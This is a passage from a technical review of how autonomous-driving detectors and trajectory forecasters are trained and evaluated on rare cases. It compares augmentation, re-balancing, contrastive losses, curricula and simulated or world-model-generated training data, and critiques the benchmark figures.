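The flow can only score objects that the detector has reported, so an overturned trailer that the detector misses has no feature vector and never reaches an annotator. Size is also an imperfect measure of rarity. A city bus is longer than 7 metres but not rare, so a detector could improve on long objects by detecting buses better and still miss the trailer.

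### Augmentation that harms particular classes

Augmentation can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on some classes. The clearest evidence comes from general photographs rather than driving data. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained a standard image classifier on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They cropped each training photograph at random and varied the minimum crop size from the whole image down to 8 per cent of it. They trained 20 networks at each setting to average out chance differences.

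Allowing smaller crops raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on the class "barn spider" from 68 to 46 per cent and on "academic gown" from 62 to 40 per cent. A follow-up, *Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023), reported that augmentation reduced accuracy on individual ImageNet classes by up to 20 per cent.

Balestriero and colleagues attribute the effect to crops that no longer match their labels. A small crop of a zebra usually still shows stripes, but a small crop of a spider may show only leaves and still keep the label "barn spider". Let $f^*$ be the function that gives the correct label for any image, and $T_\alpha(x)$ the image $x$ after a crop of type $\alpha$. If $f^*(T_\alpha(x))$ differs from the original label for some crops, a network that fits all its augmented training data has learned wrong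 labels for those crops. The size of the problem varies by class, so a crop setting that is best on average can be wrong for spiders.

The number of classes that suffer from cropping depends on the network. In statistical tests of 1,000 classes at 95 per cent confidence, 4.5 per cent of classes failed to benefit from cropping with the standard classifier, compared with 0.1 per cent with ConvNeXt, a newer design. At that confidence level, chance alone could produce false findings for up to 5 per cent of classes. At 99 per cent confidence, chance could account for at most 1 per cent, but the share for the standard classifier was 2.6 per cent, so the effect is real for at least some classes.

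The damage can also carry over to another task. Balestriero and colleagues froze networks trained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer to recognise plants and animals in a different dataset. Cropping during the original training reduced accuracy on one species from 70 to 30 per cent. This matters for driving because image detectors often start from networks trained on general photographs. The detector that Ma and colleagues used was first trained on ImageNet and COCO, another photograph collection.

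These experiments did not measure harm to road users, and lidar detectors do not usually crop their input in this way. But other augmentations could cause similar problems in driving. Randomly changing the colours of camera images probably does not harm the detection of cars, which come in many colours, but it could remove the clue that distinguishes a police officer from another adult. An average over ten or 18 classes could improve even if the detection of police officers got worse. The experiments are a good reason to report the effect of every augmentation on each class, which Zhu and colleagues did not do for theirs.

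### Few rare objects in the test sets

Rare classes are also rare in the test data. The nuScenes validation set contains 150 of the 850 scenes used for training and validation, so a class with fewer than 5,000 annotations should have fewer than about 1,000 there. At two annotated frames a second, a stroller that stays in view for a whole scene yields about 40 annotations, so 1,000 annotations could come from as few as 25 strollers.

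With so few objects, scores are a poor guide to how well a detector finds strollers in general. If a detector reliably finds 8 out of 10 different strollers, a 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate on similar strollers runs from about 44 to 97 per cent. *GA-EIRFS* repeated the training with new random starting values to measure how much the score varies between training runs. All the runs used the same test set, so this variation doesn't include the effect of which strollers happened to be recorded.

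The test also counts a detection only if the object fits one of 18 predefined classes, which include catch-all categories such as "debris". If a recording contained a horse-drawn cart and the annotators had no class for it, missing the cart would not lower a detector's score, but reporting it as a vehicle might. The class averages do not show how well a detector handles unusual forms within a class, such as double strollers.

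## Experiments on predicting rare movements

Detection datasets have class labels, so engineers can count the examples that contain strollers and repeat them. A forecasting network outputs a path, and no two recorded paths are exactly alike. Lian, Zhang and Li (2025) note in *CDKFormer* that such targets have no hard boundaries between classes. Researchers therefore have to define which movements are rare before training can favour them. They have used several definitions, which pick out largely different movements.

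### What counts as a rare movement

Makansi and colleagues rated the difficulty of each case by the error of a simple forecast. They used a Kalman filter to estimate a road user's position and velocity from recent measurements, then extended the motion in a straight line. The further the true path departed from that line, the harder they rated the case. A pedestrian who swerves around a group is therefore rated harder than one who walks straight on. A car turning right from a right-turn lane is also rated hard, although a network with a map can forecast that turn easily.

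In *FEND*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead ranked cases by a trained network's error, and this considerably changes which cases fall in the tail. Both groups tested the same network, an improved version of the forecaster Trajectron++, on ETH-UCY, a collection of overhead recordings of pedestrians. The network's final displacement error averaged 0.87 metres on the 1 per cent of cases hardest for the Kalman filter, but 2.54 metres on the 1 per cent hardest for the network itself. Both figures count only the best of several forecast paths, usually 20.

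Wang and colleagues also sorted paths by shape. Their program shifts and rotates the paths so that they all line up at the moment of the forecast, condenses each path's past and future movement into a short list of numbers, and groups similar lists into clusters. In one ETH-UCY scene, the network's average error was about 0.1 metres in some clusters and about 2 metres in others. Clusters can separate a sharp turn from a sudden acceleration, which an error score cannot do. However, Wang and colleagues used the clusters only for training and chose their test cases by error.

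Lian and colleagues combined error with rarity. They fitted six overlapping bell curves to the end points of the paths in Argoverse 2 and gave a path a high rarity score $S_r$ if it ended where few others do. With $S_d$ for the error of a trained network, the tail score is

$$S = \sqrt{S_d \times S_r},$$

so a path scores low if either factor is close to zero. Even in the tenth of paths with the highest scores, only 27 per cent involved a clear turn. The rest went straight ahead, though often with larger changes of speed than usual.

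Rao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL*, added two measures that depend only on recorded motion. State complexity is a weighted sum of the highest turning rate and the highest jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. Collision risk is the inverse of the time to collision. If another road user has position $c$ and velocity $v$ relative to the one whose path the network forecasts, the risk is

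$$y_r = \max \frac{[-\,c \cdot v]_+}{\lVert c \rVert^2},$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ turns negative values into zero and the maximum covers all other road users and all time steps. A car travelling at 50 km/h with a pedestrian 14 metres ahead has a score of about 1 per second, because it would reach the pedestrian in about a second. But the formula does not check whether the two would actually collide. Two cars that pass each other at 50 km/h in neighbouring lanes, 3.5 metres apart, can reach a score of about 4. Ordinary traffic on a two-lane road can therefore count as extremely risky.

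Rao and colleagues then compared the tails that error, risk and complexity select in nuScenes. They divided the number of cases that two tails share by the number in either. Two random selections that each contain a share $q$ of all cases would have an expected overlap of about $q/(2-q)$, which the last column gives for comparison:

| Size of each tail | Error and risk | Error and complexity | Risk and complexity | Two random selections |
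|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 10.7% | 13.0% | 17.0% | 11.1% |
| 10 per cent | 5.2% | 6.8% | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| 5 per cent | 1.4% | 4.8% | 5.7% | 2.6% |

Rao and colleagues interpret the falling overlap as a sign that the tails become more distinct towards the extremes. But random selections also overlap less as they shrink, which accounts for much of the fall. More importantly, the first column shows that error and collision risk overlap about as much as they would by chance, and less than that in the smallest tails. By this measure, cases with high forecast error are no more likely than others to have high collision risk.

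The same group has also reported conflicting results on how hard dangerous cases are to forecast. In *AMD*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025) found that the riskiest 1 per cent of nuScenes cases had a lower final error at six seconds (0.72 metres) than the average case (0.88 metres). In *SAIL*, the average was again 0.88 metres, but the riskiest 1 per cent had an error of 1.50 metres. Both studies based risk on time to collision, so small differences in how they calculated it may have changed which cases counted as risky.

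### Errors that more examples cannot fix

Ranking by error also mixes rare movements with movements that nobody could have forecast from the data. Makansi and colleagues describe a failure in which a pedestrian unexpectedly turned back. Rao and colleagues describe cars that braked for something hidden from view, and cars that stopped at a junction when the network had no information about the traffic lights. Stopping at a red light is very common, but this missing information alone can put it in the tail.

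Oversampling rare movements can make forecasts worse. Suppose 100 cars approach a junction and ten stop, but nothing in the data distinguishes those ten from the other 90. A network that usually forecasts driving on will make large errors on those ten. If the training program then shows each of them nine times as often, the network learns to expect a stop half the time instead of a tenth. Oversampling causes false alarms in detection in the same way.

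Zhang, Pourkeshavarz and Rasouli (2024), in *TrACT*, tracked the error on each case during training. They called a case "hard" if its error stayed high throughout and "confusing" if its error fluctuated and ended high. In nuScenes, 4 per cent of cases were hard and 11 per cent confusing. A further 20 per cent started badly but improved, and the remaining 66 per cent were easy from the start. These categories give more information than the final error alone, but they do not separate rare cases from unpredictable ones. For example, a network without traffic-light data could be wrong about the same car in every epoch, or change its forecast from one epoch to the next.

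Choosing test cases by one network's errors also favours any network compared with it. Suppose two equally good networks each make a 5-metre error on their own random 1 per cent of cases and a 0.3-metre error on the rest. On the first network's worst 1 per cent, its error averages 5 metres and the second network's about 0.35. The second appears 93 per cent better, but choosing the cases by its errors instead would reverse the result. Real errors are less random than this because some cases are hard for every network, but this effect probably accounts for part of any improvement over the network used to choose the cases.

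### Pulling hard cases together

A forecasting network turns each case into a feature vector and then produces paths from it. Makansi and colleagues found that the vectors of hard cases were scattered among those of easy ones. For example, a pedestrian who was about to follow a group had almost the same vector as pedestrians who walked straight ahead, so the network forecast much the same path for all of them.

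To change this, Makansi and colleagues added a contrastive loss, which rewards the network for giving similar vectors to cases of similar difficulty. Let $z_i$ be the vector of case $i$, and let $P_i$ be the other cases in the batch whose Kalman error is close to that of $i$. The added loss is

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{j \in P_i} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(z_i \cdot z_k/\tau)},$$

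where $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between more and less similar vectors. The loss falls when $z_i$ points in the same direction as the vectors in $P_i$ and away from the others. The network still trains on its ordinary forecasting loss as well. When Makansi and colleagues used the contrastive loss alone, all hard cases collapsed to the same point and the vectors no longer contained the information needed to forecast a path.

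They compared this with plain re-balancing. The hardest 1 per cent are those with the largest Kalman errors, and the figures are final displacement errors in metres:

| Training | ETH-UCY, all | ETH-UCY, hardest 1% | nuScenes, all | nuScenes, hardest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 1.02 |
| Resampling | 0.53 | 1.22 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Reweighting, inverse frequency | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 1.67 |
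| Reweighting, effective number | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 1.71 |
| Contrastive loss | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

The contrastive loss reduced the error on the hardest cases by 17 to 18 per cent without increasing the average error. On ETH-UCY it helped mainly in the most extreme cases, and the error on the hardest 3 per cent fell only from 1.07 to 1.03 metres. Resampling increased the error even on the hard cases, which Makansi and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the repeated examples.

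Re-balancing did much better when the network forecast where a road user would appear in the car's camera image. On the hardest 1 per cent of nuScenes cases, effective-number weights reduced the error from 36.2 to 15.5, while the contrastive loss reduced it only to 27.5. But the weights also raised the average error from 7.1 to 16.5, so the network became about as inaccurate on ordinary cases as on hard ones.

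### From FEND to SAIL

Makansi and colleagues group all hard cases by difficulty, so a sharp turn can fall in the same group as a sudden acceleration. Wang and colleagues group them by the shape of the path and use a small additional network to adjust the forecaster's final stage to each case. Zhang and colleagues use their four groups based on training history. In *AMD*, Rao and colleagues recalculate the clusters during training and add altered copies of the paths.

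SAIL, the newest of these methods, works as follows:

1. The program calculates the error, collision risk and state complexity of each path.
2. From these three numbers, a small network chooses one of four alterations: simplifying the path, shifting it, deleting random points or keeping only a section.
3. A first contrastive loss pulls the original and its altered copy together and pushes away the cases that resemble them most.
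4. After ten epochs, the program starts sorting the vectors into five clusters, which it updates every five epochs.
5. A second contrastive loss pulls the members of each cluster together, with more weight on those that are still far apart.
6. The forecaster also has to estimate the three numbers from step 1, which encourages it to keep that information in its vectors.

These studies report results on ETH-UCY for a tail defined by the improved Trajectron++'s own errors. The final errors, in metres, are:

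| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 5% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved Trajectron++ | 2.54 | 1.50 | 0.32 |
| + resampling | 2.17 | 1.52 | 0.47 |
| + reweighting | 2.47 | 1.40 | 0.32 |
| + contrastive loss (2021) | 2.33 | 1.32 | 0.32 |
| FEND (2023) | 2.13 | 1.19 | 0.32 |
| TrACT (2024) | 2.00 | 1.18 | 0.32 |
| AMD (2025) | 1.75 | 1.16 | 0.27 |
| SAIL (2026) | 1.69 | 1.17 | 0.27 |

The error on the hardest 1 per cent has fallen by a third since 2021, but the error on the hardest 5 per cent has barely changed since FEND. Resampling beat the original contrastive loss on the hardest 1 per cent, but its average error was much higher. Reweighting left the average error unchanged here but raised it by 75 per cent in the test by Makansi and colleagues on the same dataset. Results for plain re-balancing evidently depend heavily on the implementation. *SAIL* repeats the earlier figures for both baselines,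 so its comparison does not show which implementation is more representative.

On nuScenes, SAIL had a final error of 1.58 metres on the hardest 1 per cent of cases, 0.98 metres on the hardest 5 per cent and 0.23 metres overall. Rao and colleagues report that its error on the hardest 1 per cent is 29 per cent lower than that of the best earlier method in their table. The table leaves out AMD, an earlier method with an error of 1.66 metres on the hardest 1 per cent and 0.21 metres overall. SAIL's error is 5 per cent lower than AMD's on the hardest 1 per cent and slightly higher overall.

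The nuScenes figures also mix two sets of measurements. Wang and colleagues reported an error of 3.09 metres for the improved Trajectron++ on its hardest 1 per cent of cases, and 2.85 metres after adding the contrastive loss, an 8 per cent reduction. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the evaluation, they got 4.43 and 3.09 metres, a 30 per cent reduction. *AMD* and *SAIL* combine Zhang's 4.43 with Wang's 2.85 in their tables, which makes the contrastive loss appear to reduce the error by 36 per cent.

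Part of the progress comes from better networks rather than better treatment of rare cases. AMD's network had an error of 2.41 metres on the hardest 1 per cent of nuScenes even without its contrastive losses, clustering and altered paths, lower than the 2.50 reported for FEND. Adding all of them reduced the error to 1.66. The altered paths contributed to this reduction, since leaving out only those raised the error to 2.05. SAIL's tailored alterations also did better than random ones, with an error of 1.58 metres compared with 1.88.

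### Smaller gains with a stronger network

Lian and colleagues tested the older methods on QCNet, a strong recent forecaster, using the Argoverse 2 dataset of 250,000 scenarios. On the 5 per cent of cases with the highest tail scores, QCNet had a final error of 3.55 metres. Resampling reduced it to 3.48, reweighting to 3.50, the contrastive loss to 3.49 and FEND to 3.46. These reductions are between 1 and 3 per cent, and all four methods raised the overall error, from 1.41 metres to between 1.43 and 1.45. In this test, the more elaborate methods, the contrastive loss and FEND, had almost no advantage over resampling and reweighting.

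CDKFormer, the network that Lian and colleagues propose, had an error of 2.92 metres on the same cases and 1.42 metres overall. It receives extra inputs measuring how far the scene departs from normal driving, such as recent changes in a car's speed and heading and its speed relative to surrounding traffic. Without those inputs, the error on these cases was 3.10 metres, so most of the improvement over QCNet came from other parts of the design. CDKFormer also has a component that gives tail cases more weight in training, but removing it raised the error only to 2.94 metres.

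### Changing the mix of training scenes

A simpler approach is to remove some of the easy cases. Zhang and colleagues trained the improved Trajectron++ on nuScenes after randomly deleting cases from the easy group, which reduced the dataset by about 20 per cent. The error on the hardest 1 per cent fell from 4.43 to 3.10 metres, and the average stayed at 0.32. This was about as good as the contrastive loss in the same study, which gave an error of 3.09 metres on the hardest 1 per cent with the full dataset. However, deleting easy cases made the network's probability estimates for each path less accurate on average.

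Zhang and colleagues did not report results for a second network trained on the full data. Retraining alone would probably have reduced the error on the tail somewhat, because they had used the first network's errors to define the tail. Even so, the average error did not rise, which weakens the objection by Makansi and colleagues that discarding common cases wastes too much data.

Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues at Waymo (2022) found something similar for a network that drives the car rather than forecasting others' movements. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, they trained the network to imitate recorded driving. Training on a 10 per cent subset of the data worked as well as training on all of it, so recording more of the same driving would not have helped. When they prioritised difficult scenes, still using only 10 per cent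 of the data, the network had 15 per cent fewer collisions than one trained on the full dataset and kept to its route 14 per cent better.

These results come from closed-loop tests, in which the network's decisions affect what happens next, so an early mistake can lead to situations that the recorded data does not contain. Most forecasting studies use open-loop tests, which compare the network's output with a fixed recording.

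The definition of difficulty may have mattered as much as the change in the data mix. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) uses the same kind of difficulty model, which predicts from a recorded scene whether one of Waymo's planners would have a collision or near miss if it drove through the scene in simulation. The model was trained on 5,600 scenes that people had labelled as having such an outcome and 80,000 without one. It can therefore prioritise a scene that is easy to forecast but dangerous to drive through, which a ranking by displacement error would miss.

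Such a difficulty model reflects the weaknesses of one planner, and another planner may fail in different scenarios. *Continual Driving Policy Optimization with Closed-Loop Individualized Curricula* (2023) therefore updates the difficulty estimates as the driving network improves. Its program runs the current network through a random sample of scenarios, records which ones end in a collision, and trains a model to predict collisions in the rest of the library. The next round of training favours scenarios with a high predicted risk of collision but keeps some easier ones, so that the network doesn't lose the ability to handle them.

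Both approaches depend on a library of recorded or prepared scenes. Bronstein and colleagues showed that the choice of scenes can matter more than their number. This fits Mobileye's theoretical argument that each further reduction in error requires far more ordinary data. Bronstein and colleagues' result doesn't show how many examples of a particular rare movement a network needs.

### Forecast errors and safe driving

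The experiments with contrastive losses and the tests on QCNet are all open-loop, so they do not show whether a car using the better forecasts would have fewer collisions. Zhang and colleagues came closest to a safety measure by counting forecasts that leave the road. On the hardest 1 per cent of nuScenes cases, TrACT reduced the share of cases with at least one off-road point from 6.5 to 4.0 per cent, while the share over all cases stayed at about 0.2 per cent. Forecasts that stay on the road are more plausible, but they can still fail to predict that a car is about to pull out.

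Scoring only the best of several paths also overstates how useful the forecasts are to a planner, which must act before the right path is clear. Over six seconds in nuScenes, the best of SAIL's five paths ended an average of 2.4 metres from the true position, but the path it rated most likely ended 6.5 metres away. In half the cases, none of the five ended within 2 metres. In the 1 per cent of cases where SAIL did worst, its best path was off by an average of 17.2 metres, compared with 18.8 metres for the best competing network on its own worst cases.

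Large errors at six seconds may do little harm, because a car updates its forecasts as it drives. On the riskiest 1 per cent of cases, SAIL's error was 0.40 metres at two seconds and 1.50 metres at six. Failing to forecast a cyclist's turn may not matter if the car detects the turn while it still has room to brake, but it may no longer have that room if the wrong forecast made it speed up. An open-loop score does not distinguish between these two cases.

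Bronstein and colleagues' closed-loop result is evidence that training on difficult scenes can prevent collisions, at least for a network that imitates drivers. They chose the scenes by predicted difficulty for a planner rather than by forecast error, so the result is not evidence that reducing displacement error would also prevent collisions. In nuScenes, very few of the cases with the largest forecast errors are also among the riskiest, so a method could greatly reduce those errors without affecting most of the cases that count as dangerous.

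## Experiments with simulated and generated training data

Developers can simulate or generate extra examples of rare cases, such as dense fog or a truck hidden behind its own load. One approach starts from a real recording and uses physics to calculate what the sensors would have measured in other weather. Another uses a world model, a generative model that produces plausible driving video or sensor data from a description or a starting scene. Networks trained with such data have usually scored better on real recordings, but some of the gains reported for world models came from longer training rather than from the generated scenes.

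### Adding fog and snow to real lidar scans

Fog weakens a laser pulse on its way to an object and back. If $\alpha$ measures how much light the fog absorbs and scatters per metre, an object at distance $R$ returns an echo that is weaker than in clear air by the factor

$$e^{-2\alpha R}.$$

When visibility is 50 metres, $\alpha$ is about 0.06. A car 25 metres away then returns 5 per cent of its clear-air echo, and a car 50 metres away returns 0.25 per cent. The droplets also reflect some light, so the sensor may report a point in empty air.

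*Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021) applied these calculations to recorded scans. For every point in a clear-weather scan, the program compares the weakened echo from the object with the echo from the fog and keeps the stronger. The bounding boxes stay valid because the objects have not moved. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Hahner et al., 2022) placed virtual snowflakes along each laser line, calculated how they change each beam's measurement, and also simulated wet ground.

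Both studies trained detectors on clear-weather scans altered to simulate fog or snowfall, then tested them on real fog or snowfall from the Seeing Through Fog dataset. These detectors did better in real bad weather than those trained only on clear scans, and training with simulated snow did not make them worse in clear weather. Testing on real data matters because a detector tested on simulated fog could score well by learning quirks of the simulator.

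This approach works for fog because the physics is well understood and the program only has to change existing measurements. It cannot add a kind of vehicle that the scans lack. Graphics-based simulators can, but their scenes often look unrealistic and each new kind of scene takes a lot of engineering, as Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*.

### From a road layout to a labelled video

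Cosmos-Drive-Dreams is Nvidia's system for generating driving videos. It works as follows:

1. A program takes the map and labelled boxes from a real drive and draws them as the car's camera would see them, with lane lines, road edges, signs and a box for each road user.
2. A language model rewrites a description of the drive, changing the weather or time of day but leaving the road and traffic alone.
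3. A video model generates a front-camera video that fits both the drawing and the new description.
4. A second video model adds the views from the other cameras.
5. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, looks for faults such as objects that vanish or change shape, and the program discards the faulty clips.

Ren and colleagues used a video model to generate seven versions of each real clip: golden hour, morning, night, rain, snow, sun and fog. The generated clips need no manual labelling, because the box that specifies where the model draws a car also serves as the car's label. The last step of the process removed 3 per cent of the clips.

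Other systems edit a recorded scene instead of generating a whole one. Dream4Drive extracts the depth, surface directions and edges from a recorded video and renders a 3D model of an object, such as a bus, at a chosen position. A video model then merges the object into the scene and adds shadows and reflections. This is a more realistic version of copy-paste, and the object's label again follows from its position.

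*LTDA-Drive* (Yurt, Ye and colleagues, 2025) replaced common objects with rare ones. Its program erases a car from a photograph, an image model paints a cyclist in its place, and a language model checks whether the cyclist fits the new box. On the KITTI dataset, this roughly doubled the number of labelled cyclists, to 1,509. Cyclist AP at the benchmark's middle difficulty rose from 9.0 to 12.2, while AP for the easiest cars fell from 60.4 to 57.9. The paper compared the results only with training on the original data, so it doesn't show that generated cyclists work better than repeated or pasted ones. The 3.2-point gain is also not much larger than the variation in cyclist AP that *GA-EIRFS* found on KITTI.

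### How the gains depend on the amount of real data

Ren and colleagues trained networks for several tasks with and without generated clips and tested them on real recordings. The table shows the results with the most generated clips they tried for each task:

| Task | Real training clips | Real clips only | With generated clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane detection (F1, higher is better) | 2,000 | 0.532 | 0.566 |
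| Vehicle detection (AP, 0 to 1) | 2,000 | 0.299 | 0.337 |
| Vehicle detection (AP, 0 to 1) | 20,000 | 0.459 | 0.489 |
| Planning the car's own path (error) | 30,000 | 1.307 | 1.183 |
| Planning the car's own path (error) | 135,000 | 1.026 | 0.976 |

F1 accounts for both missed and falsely reported lane lines. The AP used here allows some error in distance, which is hard to judge from a camera image.

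Generated clips helped less when there were more real ones. In fog, they improved lane detection by 9.4 per cent with 2,000 real clips but by 2.4 per cent with 20,000. Ren and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to saturation rather than a limit of generated data, and expect more varied descriptions to help.

In path planning, training on 30,000 real clips with three generated clips for each real one gave an error of 1.183, while training on 50,000 real clips alone gave 1.182. Adding 90,000 generated clips per epoch therefore helped about as much in this test as adding 20,000 real ones, which could still be worthwhile where recording and labelling are expensive.

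Adding more generated clips did not always help. For vehicle detection with six cameras, AP rose from 0.333 to 0.345 with one generated clip for every two real ones, but only to 0.335 with equal numbers. A stricter version of the score, which penalises distance errors, was slightly lower with equal numbers than with no generated clips (0.219 against 0.221). Generated lidar scans raised AP for buses from 0.155 to 0.181 in the smaller of two tests but lowered AP for cars from 0.371 to 0.366.

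Ren and colleagues also tried Albumentations, a widely used software library that imitates rain, fog and darkness by altering the pixels of real images. With 2,000 real clips and an equal number of altered or generated ones, the F1 scores for lane detection were:

| Test clips | Real clips only | With pixel filters | With generated clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.532 | 0.546 | 0.566 |
| Rain | 0.458 | 0.483 | 0.506 |
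| Fog | 0.524 | 0.551 | 0.572 |
| Night | 0.547 | 0.558 | 0.581 |

The filters achieved about half of the improvement in rain and fog with a tiny fraction of the computation. But on the Waymo dataset, they lowered the score in extreme weather from 0.378 to 0.369, while generated clips raised it to 0.404.

The comparison with filters is also the fairest in the study. Ren and colleagues kept the number of epochs fixed and added the generated clips to each epoch, so a network trained on equal numbers of real and generated clips apparently took twice as many steps as one trained only on real clips. They do not mention correcting for this. The network trained with filters received the same number of extra clips, so this problem does not affect the difference between the last two columns.

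Most of these results concern rare weather rather than rare objects or events. For a more targeted test, Ren and colleagues collected 1,000 real clips with sharp left turns or with vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists. They set 400 aside for testing and generated 3,000 clips in varied weather from the other 600. Adding the generated clips reduced the path error from 0.774 to 0.692 in scenes with vulnerable road users and from 1.269 to 1.186 in left turns. The error over all scenes hardly changed (0.920 and 0.923). Generated data made up no more than 2 per cent of the training set, so extra training steps are unlikely to explain the gain. Repeating the 600 real clips might have produced part of it, but the study did not test this.

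### Equal training time

In October 2025, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, argued that earlier studies had given generated data an unfair advantage. Those studies usually trained a detector on generated data first and then on real data, which took twice as many epochs as training the baseline on real data alone. Zeng and colleagues gave the baseline the same number of epochs. The table shows mAP for the ten standard nuScenes classes. Panacea and SubjectDrive are earlier video generators, and Dream4Drive is Zeng and colleagues' own:

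| Training data | Training length | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | Normal | 34.5 |
| Real and Panacea | Double | 37.1 |
| Real and SubjectDrive | Double | 38.1 |
| Real only | Double | 38.4 |
| Real and Dream4Drive | Double | 38.7 |

SubjectDrive appears to add 3.6 points over the baseline with normal training, but it scores 0.3 points below the baseline with equal training, and Panacea scores 1.3 points below that baseline. Three other generators scored between 35.4 and 36.2 with double training, although one of those figures covers only cars, trucks and buses. Real data alone also scored higher in tracking, at 34.1 compared with 33.7 for both Panacea and SubjectDrive.

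The detector had evidently not finished learning from the real data after the usual number of epochs, so almost any additional training would have improved it. Class-balanced sampling on nuScenes caused the same problem because it lengthened each epoch. In both cases, researchers have to train the baseline for longer too before they can credit the improvement to the new data.

Dream4Drive added only 420 generated frames to 28,130 real ones, so its training was nearly as long as the baseline's. Zeng and colleagues inserted one object from each of the ten classes into seven recorded scenes and used six frames from each resulting video. They also tried pasting the same objects into the frames without the video model. At a higher image resolution, the mAP scores were:

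| Training length | Real only | With plain pasting | With Dream4Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.1 | 40.1 | 40.7 |
| Double | 42.2 | 42.9 | 43.6 |
| Triple | 43.1 | 43.1 | 44.5 |

Dream4Drive's generated frames added 4.6 points with normal training and 1.4 points with double or triple training. Doubling the training on real data alone added more, 6.1 points. Plain pasting added 4.0 points with normal training but nothing with triple training, so Dream4Drive's shadows and reflections seem to matter for the gain that remains with longer training.

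The lasting gain is probably real, because the scores differed by at most 0.2 points when Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other randomly chosen sets of scenes. The 0.3-point gain at the lower resolution is too close to that variation to mean much.

It is harder to say why such a small number of frames helps at all. With normal training, car AP rose by 3.8 points. Only 42 frames had a car inserted, and nearly all of the real frames already contained cars, so the extra cars can hardly explain the gain. Perhaps the unusual frames made the detector learn faster, which would fit the smaller gains with longer training.

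The gains were also uneven across classes. After triple training, AP rose from 36.7 to 40.8 for buses, from 15.4 to 19.0 for trailers and from 13.2 to 16.4 for construction vehicles. It fell from 45.4 to 43.9 for bicycles and from 63.2 to 62.1 for barriers.

Using 35 scenes instead of seven made the results worse. With double training, mAP fell from 43.6 to 42.3, almost exactly the score without generated frames. Zeng and colleagues suspect that too much unusual material dilutes the ordinary examples. Adding rainy and night-time versions of the original 420 frames improved results by 0.3 to 0.6 points. In Ren and colleagues' path-planning test, by contrast, adding more generated clips kept reducing the error, though by less and less. Dream4Drive may have reached its limit so much sooner because it puts objects where they rarely appear, whereas Ren and colleagues' clips kept the real traffic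 and changed mainly its appearance.

### A truck carrying trees

M⁴World, a system from the Chinese company Meituan, generates synchronised camera video and lidar scans. Users can specify each object's appearance as well as its position. In *M4World*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested it on a truck hauling large trees. From behind, the branches hide almost the whole truck. Meituan had fewer than five clips of such a truck in hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings.

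After training on general driving data, the model still could not generate such rare objects reliably. So Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small set of added parameters on the few real clips of tree-hauling trucks, mixed in equal parts with ordinary driving. This in effect oversampled the trucks while training the generator. They then generated 500 ten-second clips of the trucks, added them to 50,000 real clips and trained a detector on the combined set. Recall on 99 labelled boxes rose from one box (1.0 per cent) to 69 (69.7 per cent). The detector's mAP on ordinary objects stayed almost the same (66.7 and 66.8).

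This is the largest gain on a single rare object in these experiments, and the extra training from 500 clips among 50,000 is too small to explain it. But Cheng and colleagues did not compare this detector with one that had seen the few real clips more often, so the benefit of generating new clips is unknown. They also do not report precision for these trucks. A detector that mistook many roadside bushes for trucks could have the same recall, although the steady mAP on ordinary objects makes many false alarms unlikely.

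The test is also small. Meituan's cameras record ten frames a second, so the 99 boxes could come from about ten seconds of footage of one truck. Cheng and colleagues do not state how many trucks the boxes show or whether any of them appeared in the clips used to fine-tune the generator. If any did, the test partly measures how well the detector recognises those particular trucks.

### Driving in simulation

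In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used generated data to train a driving network, Alpamayo R1, and tested it in closed loop. Many recordings of rare events come from a single front camera, but Alpamayo R1 also needs views to the left and right. Their system keeps the real recording of the event, estimates the car's movement from it, and generates the missing views.

They fine-tuned Alpamayo R1 on different sets of data and ran it through difficult scenes in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs real places in three dimensions. In each cell of the table, the first figure is a driving score, for which higher is better, and the second is the share of scenes with a collision:

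| Additional training data | Complex junctions | Cyclists | Uncommon vehicles | Work zones | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.457, 71.4% | 0.534, 50.0% | 0.575, 50.0% | 0.683, 50.0% | 0.534, 58.8% |
| Ordinary driving | 0.659, 25.0% | 0.670, 0% | 0.733, 0% | 0.936, 0% | 0.716, 11.1% |
| Ordinary driving and rare events, real side views | 0.743, 0% | 0.688, 0% | 0.758, 0% | 0.938, 0% | 0.764, 0% |
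| Ordinary driving and rare events, generated side views | 0.747, 0% | 0.662, 0% | 0.717, 0% | 0.935, 0% | 0.748, 0% |
| The same plus Waymo events, real side views | 0.691, 12.5% | 0.691, 0% | 0.735, 0% | 0.958, 0% | 0.736, 5.6% |
| The same plus Waymo events, generated side views | 0.699, 12.5% | 0.689, 0% | 0.765, 0% | 0.950, 0% | 0.748, 5.6% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that the driving score rose from 0.534 to 0.748 and collisions fell to zero. But training on 10,000 randomly chosen ordinary drives accounts for about 85 per cent of the rise in score, and reduced collisions from 58.8 to 11.1 per cent. After that training, the network no longer collided in scenes with cyclists, uncommon vehicles or work zones, so adding rare events with generated side views could not reduce collisions there, and driving scores in those scenes fell slightly. All of the additional benefit came from complex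 junctions.

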